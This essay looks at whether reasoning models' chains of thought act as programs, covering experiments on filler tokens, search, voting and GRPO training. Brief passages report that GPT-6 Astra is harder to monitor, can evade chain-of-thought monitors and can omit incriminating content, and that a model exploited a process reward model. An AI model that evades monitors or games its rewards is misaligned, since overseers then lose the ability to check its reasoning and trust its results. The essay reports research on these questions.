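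The analysis covered 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier idea had the largest effects. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations had smaller effects, because the model usually produced the same calculation once it had chosen a plan.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first working toward 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that ended in the right answer fell. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. The model calculated that the number was 419,430, found that this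 takes 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with its earlier figure of 20, checked its arithmetic and explained the difference by the leading zero. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence, as Zhao and colleagues did, would not have shown the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time to see which later sentences changed. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20, markedly affected the sentences in which it identified and explained the conflict, so the model was apparently using the earlier text to write the later text.

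This is the best evidence here that the content of a chain can direct what the model does. Sentence 13 works much like a line of code that calls a function, and the details then follow almost automatically. It could also cue the model to retrieve a familiar routine, consistent with Kambhampati's hypothesis. But if replacing one sentence with another of different meaning changes the model's chances so much, the wording can't be incidental. The main weakness is the sample. Bogdan and colleagues, who call their work preliminary, chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and a single decision is most likely to change the result on such problems.

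### Mazes with the wrong working

The most striking evidence on the other side comes from Kambhampati's group. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The written steps in the training data came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of distance already travelled and estimated distance left. The steps record each cell that A* adds to the list and each cell it finishes with, so a program can check every line.

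The researchers trained some models on mazes and solutions alone, and others on mazes followed by the correct A* search steps and then the solution. For a third group, they shuffled the search steps among the mazes, so each maze was followed by the steps for a different maze and then by its own correct solution. Each model learned from 500,000 examples.

| Training mazes | Working in the training data | New mazes of the same kind solved | Cave-like mazes solved |
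|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Corridors without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Corridors without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled working never wrote a valid A* search, yet they did at least as well on these tests as the models trained on correct working. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy without connecting the answers to the working. The first shuffled model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on the kind of maze it was trained on. The accuracy of the model trained on random walls with correct working rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that followed valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

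A chain can improve accuracy enormously without being a program for the task. Valmeekam and colleagues did not directly test whether the models trained on correct working followed it, because they compared models with different training and did not alter the working partway through a solution. Their standard of validity is also strict, since one illegal operation invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens. They claim only that intermediate tokens need not have an interpretable meaning.

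There are also good reasons to doubt that large reasoning models behave like these small ones. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they had not been trained on any English. A large model has been trained on many texts in which each line of working follows from the last, so it starts reinforcement learning with some ability to use what it writes. The maze models also learned to imitate working that the experimenters chose, whereas a reasoning model produces its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. If useful text leads to success more often than useless text, training should favour it. This selection could not happen in the shuffled maze models, because they had only learned to write irrelevant working.

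Valmeekam and colleagues partly answered the first objection by repeating the training comparison with Qwen3 8B, which had already learned from ordinary text. They report largely consistent results, but they again imposed the written steps on the model. Pavel Izmailov, who was part of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought at all. But every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that the failures of small open models may not carry over to the latest commercial ones.

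### Dots in place of words

If irrelevant working can help, the model may only need extra tokens on which to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this with a 34-million-parameter transformer that had to decide whether any three two-digit codes in a list added up to a multiple of ten in each digit position. The codes 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy, while models that answered immediately failed to learn the task.

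The dots helped because the model could examine a different pair of codes at each dot. But it learned to do this only when its training also included written solutions that split the task into independent parts. It did not learn from solutions in which each step depended on the previous one. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

Some large models can now use dots without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 equation puzzles like the one at the start of this section. Dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When the researchers suppressed the normal chain of thought of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 46%. But a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters gained nothing on addition problems.

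Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the models computed at the dots. They used the "logit lens", which applies the network's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which tokens they correspond to. On problems such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 and 6), DeepSeek's activations contained the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

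To test whether the model relied on these values, the researchers copied the stored activations at the dots from one equation puzzle into another that differed only in the value of y. This changed the second puzzle's answer in 35% of 409 cases, and in 6% of cases the model gave the first puzzle's answer. Most of the changes disrupted the calculation without transferring the first puzzle's result, but they show that the model was using what it had computed at the dots.

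When DeepSeek wrote its working in words and numbers, by contrast, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down, which suggests that the model calculated as it went along. Brauer and colleagues did not alter the written values, so this comparison shows when the model computed them but not whether it relied on the written values afterwards.

However, dots can't replace every chain. Unlike an informative token, a dot carries no result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots therefore remains within TC⁰, like one that writes nothing. To follow a long enough list of chair swaps, the model still has to write informative tokens.

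### Words the model does not write

Some of a model's unwritten computation may still involve words. Gurnee and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change to an activation in one layer would affect the final layer at the current and later tokens, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. For an activation h, they calculate

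softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix that the network normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model say.

The method revealed a small, changing set of words that were neither copied from the prompt nor predictions of the next token. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in its activations, though it wrote neither. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

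The model thus uses word-like concepts to reason without writing them down, which makes its unwritten reasoning less alien than one might expect. But a handful of active words such as "halfway" don't make up a list of instructions, so the findings don't show that the model stores and runs whole programs in its activations.

It is uncertain how much GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, computes outside its text. Shortly before its release, The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka, a writer on language-model design, illustrates this with a small open model that passes its input through 22 layers twice, giving 44 layers' worth of computation. He thinks it highly likely that Astra does something similar, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said only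 that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would also fit a model that had more layers but did not loop them.

If Pachocki means the depth for each token, Astra can perform at most about twice as many successive operations as GPT-4 before writing each token, so a calculation with thousands of dependent steps would still have to pass through its text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models no longer needed readable text.

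OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can more easily control what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also needs fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, but Raschka notes that this could be because Astra makes fewer mistakes. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments with altered steps on Astra because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's weights or raw chains of thought.

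### What "in natural language" would still mean

A model could depend on its chain of thought without reading it as a person would. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens as carrying the state of a calculation from one run of the network to the next, a role that may differ from their meaning in English. For example, a model could in principle use the word "wait" to store a number.

Chollet's phrase "natural language program" could be read more or less strictly. On the strictest reading, the ordinary meaning of every step would determine what the model does next. The many decorative steps and the ignored self-check rule this out for the models Zhao and colleagues tested. On the loosest reading, the model would use English words only as a private code or as filler. The maze and dot experiments show that transformers can work this way, but not that large reasoning models do so when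 they solve hard problems.

The evidence from large open models fits an intermediate view, in which the written steps work like a recipe. "Make a white sauce" leaves out most of what the cook has to do. Similarly, "convert the number to decimal" can direct a model's work while the network does much of it in its activations. The program would then be in natural language at the level of plans and important results, surrounded by a good deal of text that plays no part in the computation.

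Rewording the important steps would be a good way to test whether the model follows their English meaning. If it does, the answer should not change. If the model is using a private code, rewording should destroy the information it needs.

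## Where search and evaluation take place

A model can follow a written plan without having searched for it. If Chollet is right, something also has to produce candidate plans, judge them and decide what to try next. That could be software that controls the model, a rule that chooses among many finished chains, or the model itself, working in the text of a single chain. Chollet guessed that o3 explored a tree of partial chains using an evaluator. OpenAI has not published o3's chains, but the model's token counts and OpenAI's statements give some idea of whether he was right.

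### Three ways to search with a language model

Tree search by outside software treats a partial chain of thought like a position in a game and the next step like a move. Take the grid puzzle whose rule is to mirror the grid and turn blue to red. The software asks the model for several possible opening steps, such as "rotate by half a turn" and "mirror left to right". A value model, usually a second neural network, estimates how likely each partial chain is to end in the right answer. The software extends a promising chain, gets a new estimate and uses it to update the scores of the steps that led there. AlphaZero explores whichever step has the highest value of

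Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the step's average score so far, P is the probability the network gave it in advance, n is how often the software has tried it, and N is how often it has tried any step from this position. The constant c sets how much the software favours steps it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the software has tried the half turn eight times, with an average score of 0.2, and the reflection once, with a score of 0.3. If the network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the half turn gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.4 and the reflection gets 0.3 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.75. The software therefore tries the reflection next, although the network gave it only half the probability of the half turn.

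Sampling many chains is simpler. The software sends the model the same prompt n times, the model writes n complete chains, and the software picks one answer using a rule such as a majority vote, a score from another model or an automated test. The chains are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't help the model avoid the same mistake in another.

In a single chain, the model has to search and evaluate in the text it writes. It proposes the half turn, applies it to a demonstration, identifies the result as wrong, writes something like "wait" and proposes a reflection. No software returns it to an earlier position, so the rejected attempt stays in the text, where it may help or hinder the next attempt.

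Learning from failed attempts can save many tries. Suppose there are 500 equally likely candidates and only one is right. Independent guesses take 500 tries on average, while a search that never repeats a candidate takes about 250. If every failure also rules out half of the remaining candidates, about nine tries are enough. A single chain with good backtracking could achieve more than hundreds of independent chains if the model keeps track of what it has tried and correctly infers what each failure rules out.

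### How learned guidance reduces the cost

If one sampled chain is right with probability q, n independent chains are all wrong with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is right (pass@k, with k = n) is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.002, the probability that at least one chain contains a right answer is about 1% for six chains and about 87% for 1,024. A model that almost always fails on a puzzle can therefore produce the solution if it makes enough attempts.

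The formula applies to one puzzle at a time, and an average of q over many puzzles can mislead. Suppose q is 0.004 on half the puzzles in a set and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.002, but 1,024 chains per puzzle will produce a right answer for only about 49% of the set. More sampling can't help with the puzzles where q is zero.

There is an older version of this trade-off in the theory of program search. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs side by side and gives each a fixed share of the computer's time. If a program p has share P(p) and needs t steps to produce and check a solution, the search will finish after at most about

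t / P(p)

steps in total. Levin gave shorter programs larger shares, halving the share with each extra bit of length. A language model's learned probabilities could take the place of this preference for short programs, and that is roughly what Chollet means by search guided by deep learning.

Repeated sampling takes a similar amount of computation. If each chain is correct with probability q and has t tokens, the model needs 1/q chains on average to produce a correct one, or t/q tokens. If training raises q from 0.002 to 0.2, the average falls from 500 chains to five, so amortized search reduces the sampling needed at the time of use by a factor of 100. When q is close to 1, hardly any search remains at that stage, and the difference between Chollet's account and Kambhampati's depends on how the model came to make such good first guesses.

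Levin's method also checks each program's output, assuming that a computer can recognise a solution. Sampling does not include this check, so after a language model has written 1,024 answers, the right one still has to be identified.

### Picking the right answer

If q is 0.002, about two of the 1,024 chains will be right. If one wrong answer comes up 5% of the time, it will get about 51 votes, so a majority vote will choose it. Taking more samples makes this more certain, because the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often.

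Voting can work even when the right answer is uncommon, as long as each wrong answer is less common still. Suppose the right answer comes up 20% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5%. Six chains often contain only one right answer or none, so the vote may fail, but with 1,024 chains the right answer gets about 205 votes and no wrong answer gets many more than 51. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that majority voting raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 77.9% with single chains to 86.7%.

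To find rarer answers, a system needs an evaluator, and the evaluator has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

If 0.2% of answers are right (q = 0.002) and the evaluator accepts 1% of wrong answers, about one in six accepted answers is right. If it accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, the share rises to about two in three. When right answers are rarer, the evaluator needs a lower false-positive rate to keep that share the same.

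*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's own account, describes how a version of o1 called o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, but the rules allowed only 50 submissions per problem. To choose among the programs, OpenAI's software ran them on test inputs that the model had generated and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned score and the number of failures on the contest's public examples and the generated tests.

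The 50 programs chosen by o1-ioi's selection method earned 213 points. Fifty random ones would have earned 156 on average, and submitting all 10,000 would have earned 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The 10,000 therefore included better programs, but the selection method recovered only about a quarter of the points that random choice missed. An evaluator that can run code still helps a lot. On the programming contest site Codeforces, rejecting every program that failed the public examples raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full selection method raised it to 2214.

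Later systems have had more success with outside selection. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) also grouped programs by behaviour and ranked the groups. They reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes GenCorrect, which generates solutions and refines them in a loop. Later candidates can depend on earlier ones, which makes GenCorrect closer to program search than a vote is. But in both systems, people designed the search procedure and the model supplied the candidates.

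### What the o3 results can tell us

OpenAI had ARC Prize test o3 before its release on 100 semi-private puzzles from the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. This version is usually called the o3 preview. ARC Prize published results for two settings:

| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
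| Tokens per sample | About 56,000 | About 56,000 |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The tokens per sample are the totals divided by the number of puzzles and samples. ARC Prize revised the cost estimates in 2025, using a price of $80 per million tokens. A person would solve one of these puzzles for about $5.

The average sample was the same length in both settings, so the higher-compute setting just produced more samples of the same kind. Chollet took the token count as a sign of search, but if o3 had used the extra computation to explore one tree more deeply, the token count would not have to be so nearly proportional to the number of samples. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made much the same calculation in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) and concluded that o3 was an ordinary language model writing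 long chains of thought, with no tree search.

The calculation doesn't completely rule out a tree search, because each sample could have been a separate tree search of about 56,000 tokens, and outsiders would see the same totals. But Lambert's explanation needs fewer assumptions and agrees with what OpenAI has said. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, described the o models as still "just" language models, trained with reinforcement learning. He compared that training to AlphaGo's. This comparison may have encouraged the idea of a tree, since AlphaGo also searched a tree of moves while it played.

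OpenAI's programming paper says more specifically that o3, unlike o1-ioi, does not depend on human-designed test-time strategies for coding, and that its strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL". OpenAI had a commercial interest in presenting o3 as a general model, and the paper is about programming, not ARC. Still, the paper describes o1-ioi's selection method in detail, so it would be strange for OpenAI to leave out a tree search if o3 used one.

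ARC Prize didn't say how o3 chose its final answers on ARC, so the method is still uncertain. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has studied ARC, wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that she understood the system to return the most common answer. Lambert assumed the same because o1 pro, an expensive version of o1, reportedly worked that way. A contributor to *o3*, an online discussion of the announcement, doubted that voting alone could make use of so much computation. But o3 didn't use the extra computation very well, since about 170 times as many tokens raised its score by 12 percentage points, or less than two points for each doubling.

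The meaning of those 12 points depends on the selection rule. If o3 took a vote, it gained puzzles on which the right answer was already among the most common, and the extra samples mainly reduced the effect of chance. If an evaluator chose the answer, o3 might also have gained puzzles on which only a few chains in a thousand were right. Only the second case would resemble a search that finds a rare program and recognises it. Neither selection rule can explain the 75.7% that o3 scored with six samples. Most of its success must have come from what happened inside individual chains, or from what the model had learned before it saw the puzzles.

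The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. It scored 41% on the same set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium it returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. At high it answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right, but those puzzles were probably easier than average.

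The fall from 75.7% to 53% does not show how much the preview relied on repeated sampling or on its ARC training, because OpenAI changed too much at once. The released o3 was a different model with less computation available, tuned for chat and other products, and unlike the preview it had no direct training on ARC. ARC Prize has not reported a test of the preview without that training, which would have measured its effect. It is also not certain that the released model wrote only one chain per answer. ARC Prize was surprised by how far o3 exceeded the roughly 30% typical of single-chain systems and suggested extra sampling as one possible reason, though it called this speculative.

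### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

Chollet's guess was reasonable when he made it, because tree search had worked well in Go and chess and many researchers expected it to work for language. DeepSeek tried it while developing R1 and gave it up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, one reason was that the value model was hard to train. If its estimates are poor, the search explores the wrong branches, and the model can't improve by learning from the search.

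Tree search is much harder in language than in a board game. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model selects from more than 100,000 tokens at every step, and many of those choices make no difference to the argument. Evaluation is also harder, because a chess program can test exactly whether a position is checkmate, but a value model for language has to estimate how likely half a page of algebra is to lead to a solution.

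DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, which score individual steps of a chain. Its researchers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and the model learned to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Chollet imagined a scoring model like this inside o3, but DeepSeek could not get one to work reliably.

Using single chains without tree search, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, while OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2%, and the two had similar ratings on Codeforces. A reasoning model therefore doesn't need tree search at inference time to reach o1's level. R1 was weaker than the o3 preview, however, so its results don't directly show how o3 worked.

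Tree search may still help language models, despite DeepSeek's failure with it. *DeepSearch* (2025) added Monte Carlo tree search to reinforcement learning and reported an average of 62.95% on mathematical benchmarks, the best result at the time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while using 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. That search took place during training, when a checker can compare final answers with known solutions. An unfamiliar puzzle comes without an answer, so the value model has to be accurate without that check.

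### Backtracking inside one chain

If software wasn't searching on o3's behalf, any search took place in the chain itself. In a chain of 56,000 tokens, the model can try more than 100 rules before it answers if each one takes 500 tokens. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its errors and try a different approach when one fails, but outsiders can't count how often this happens.

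DeepSeek's researchers counted how often ten words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "retry", appeared in R1-Zero's chains of thought. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

These counts are weak evidence of search. R1-Zero's chains also grew much longer during training, and longer chains will contain more of almost any word. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a chain to 65,536 tokens, after which the chains suddenly got longer. That may account for part of the late rise in "wait". The words can also be there without any real change of direction. In DeepSeek's best-known example, the model is solving

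√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again, which gives an equation with an x⁴ term. Then it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over. In the part DeepSeek printed, the new attempt begins exactly like the old one, by squaring both sides of the original equation.

Experiments with small models give better evidence that a transformer can learn to search in text. *Stream of Search* (Gandhi et al., 2024) used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with 7 × 3 + 5 − 2. The researchers wrote out the steps of conventional search programs as text, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, and trained a transformer on it from scratch. This model solved about half of the new problems, while a model trained only on ideal solutions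 solved about a quarter. After further training to improve its own searches, the search-trained model solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original search programs could solve.

This result is hard to explain as copying the search programs, since the model eventually outperformed them. But in the maze experiments by Kambhampati's group, models trained on search steps from the wrong maze also did well, which is a reason for caution.

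In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave two larger models already trained on ordinary text, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved as much as Qwen had. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, as long as they included checking and backtracking. Llama evidently benefited from learning how to approach a problem, since the wrong answers could not have taught it the solutions.

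However, a model can benefit from backtracking even if it learns nothing from its failures. With a reliable check, a chain with twenty attempts gives the model twenty guesses instead of the one it gets in a shorter chain. Countdown suits this strategy because the check is simple arithmetic. Showing that the model searches efficiently would also require evidence that it avoids repeating attempts and covers the possibilities it has not tried.

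Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that current models often don't search systematically. They say a systematic search should make only valid moves, be able to reach the goal and avoid unnecessary steps. In the chains they examined, models made invalid moves, returned to possibilities they had already explored and drew conclusions that their own working did not support. The models could still look competent on small problems but did much worse as problems got larger.

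Unsystematic search can go unnoticed on small problems. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of exploring the right branch at each fork and never returns to one it overlooked. It will solve a problem with five forks 59% of the time, but one with twenty forks only 12% of the time. A program that explored every branch would take longer on the larger problem but would still find the solution.

Efficiency also varies between models. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 did nearly as well as people and repeated existing combinations less often than ordinary language models. But it tried more new combinations that failed than people or o1 did, without finding more that succeeded, so it was exploring but was worse than they were at predicting what would work. These results are from early 2025, and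 later models may search more systematically.

How well a model can search also depends on how well it judges its own attempts. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh et al., 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists unreliable self-verification among recurring failures. A model that accepts a wrong rule will stop searching too early, and one that rejects the right rule may never return to it. Long chains could indicate either problem or just a hard puzzle. ARC Prize found that o3 was wrong more often on the puzzles that took it longer. Yet when OpenAI chose o3's 50 olympiad submissions by selecting the samples that used the most computation, they scored 396 points, well above the gold-medal threshold. These findings are compatible because ARC Prize compared different puzzles, and harder ones take longer, whereas OpenAI compared attempts at the same problem, where the longer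 ones may be more careful.

In programming, o3 sometimes gets around the weakness of its own judgement by testing its code. In OpenAI's paper, it writes a slow but simple program alongside its fast one, runs both on small inputs and compares the outputs. This covers part of what o1-ioi's hand-built selection method did, but o3 learned to do it within a chain of thought. The computer does the comparison, so the evaluator is as reliable as in ordinary program synthesis, provided the simple program is correct. On a grid puzzle without code, the model has to apply the rule to the demonstrations and compare the cells itself. If it misreads a cell when it proposes the rule, it may misread the same cell when it checks.

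## What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

The base model learns some habits of proposing, checking and backtracking from human writing, and reinforcement learning changes how often the model uses them. If reinforcement learning does nothing more, Kambhampati's description of reasoning compiled into retrieval fits well. But reinforcement learning may also give the model procedures that the base model would not produce in any realistic number of attempts, which would be closer to the new ability Chollet saw in o3.

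### Scoring each chain against its group

Many open reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, the critic, to estimate how well a chain should do. GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison among chains. The model writes a group of chains for the same problem, and a checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each chain's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

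Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose three of sixteen chains are right. The mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each right chain has an advantage of 2.08 and each wrong one has −0.48. The algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly, in the direction that most increases

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ log π(yᵢ | q),

where π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the network gives to chain yᵢ on problem q. Chains that did better than the group's average become more probable, and the others become less so.

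A correct chain gets a larger advantage when correct chains are rare. If only one of the sixteen chains is right, its advantage is 3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that hard problems with only a few successes can therefore give a strong signal. But if all sixteen chains are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups.

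The algorithm also limits how far one group can change the model. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one. For each token, the algorithm tries to increase

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" keeps r between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a token in a successful chain gains nothing more once it has become 20% more probable, and a token in a failed chain loses nothing more once it has become 20% less probable.

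Every token in a chain has the same advantage, so a pointless remark in a successful chain gets as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. This may partly explain why reasoning models write so many steps that don't affect their answers.

GRPO is a form of amortized search. It uses the checker's results on one set of chains to update the network that writes the next set. Unlike a symbolic program synthesizer, which ends its search with a program it can save, GRPO discards the chains and keeps only small changes to weights that the model also uses on every other problem. The base model limits what GRPO can learn. If the model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, 97% of its groups of sixteen attempts will contain no success to learn from.

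### R1-Zero's start without worked examples

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model that learned long reasoning without first imitating human solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base. They skipped the usual training on worked examples because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a short template to prompt the model for reasoning followed by an answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers and for following the template. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

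R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of conversational examples of reasoning. This early version of R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME, lower than R1-Zero, and further reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the small number of examples. Even so, R1-Zero had learned by trial and error to do better on these problems than a model that had imitated the examples.

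R1-Zero, however, started from a base model trained on human writing, which includes textbooks, proofs and people changing their minds. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. The initial 15.6% is an average over single attempts, so it does not show how much the base model could do with more.

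### When more attempts favour the base model

Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, to measure what a model can solve given many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 2% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, the model solves A 60% of the time and never solves B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
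| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model is almost certain to solve A but still can't solve B. From 48 attempts onward, the base model solves more problems on average than the trained model. The trained model is the better choice for a single answer, but training has reduced the number of problems the model can solve with any number of attempts.

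A problem's success rate can fall in this way because all problems share the same weights. If problem A needs a standard method and problem B an unusual one, each reward for the standard method on problems like A also makes the model more likely to try it on B. Once the unusual method no longer appears in the groups sampled for B, the algorithm has no successful attempts to reinforce and can't bring the method back.

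*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The mathematical tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and some tests allowed up to 1,024 attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

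They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the base model's existing reasoning paths more likely without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the chains of a stronger one, instead raised pass@k above the base model's at every k. That fits the retrieval account, since the new patterns came from another model.

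Yue and colleagues also measured how surprising the trained model's chains were to the base model. For a chain of T tokens y₁ to y_T on problem x, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

and a lower value means that the base model finds the chain more predictable. The trained model's chains had perplexities typical of the base model's own most predictable ones. But this test used only two problems, with 16 chains from each model, and an average over tokens can hide an improbable decision. If one token in a chain of 1,000 becomes a million times less probable, the perplexity rises by only 1.4%. Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, in which a single sentence greatly changed a model's chances of success, suggest that such decisions can matter a great deal.

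Making existing steps more likely can also let a model find new chains of steps in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a problem requires four unusual decisions and the base model makes each with probability 1%. It will make all four about once in 100 million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 50%, the model will succeed about once in 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that enough random typing would eventually produce any solution, so a path can only count as already present in the base model if that model finds it within a realistic number of attempts.

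### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The pass@k comparison counts lucky answers as correct. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models can do better than random guessing even when their reasoning is faulty.

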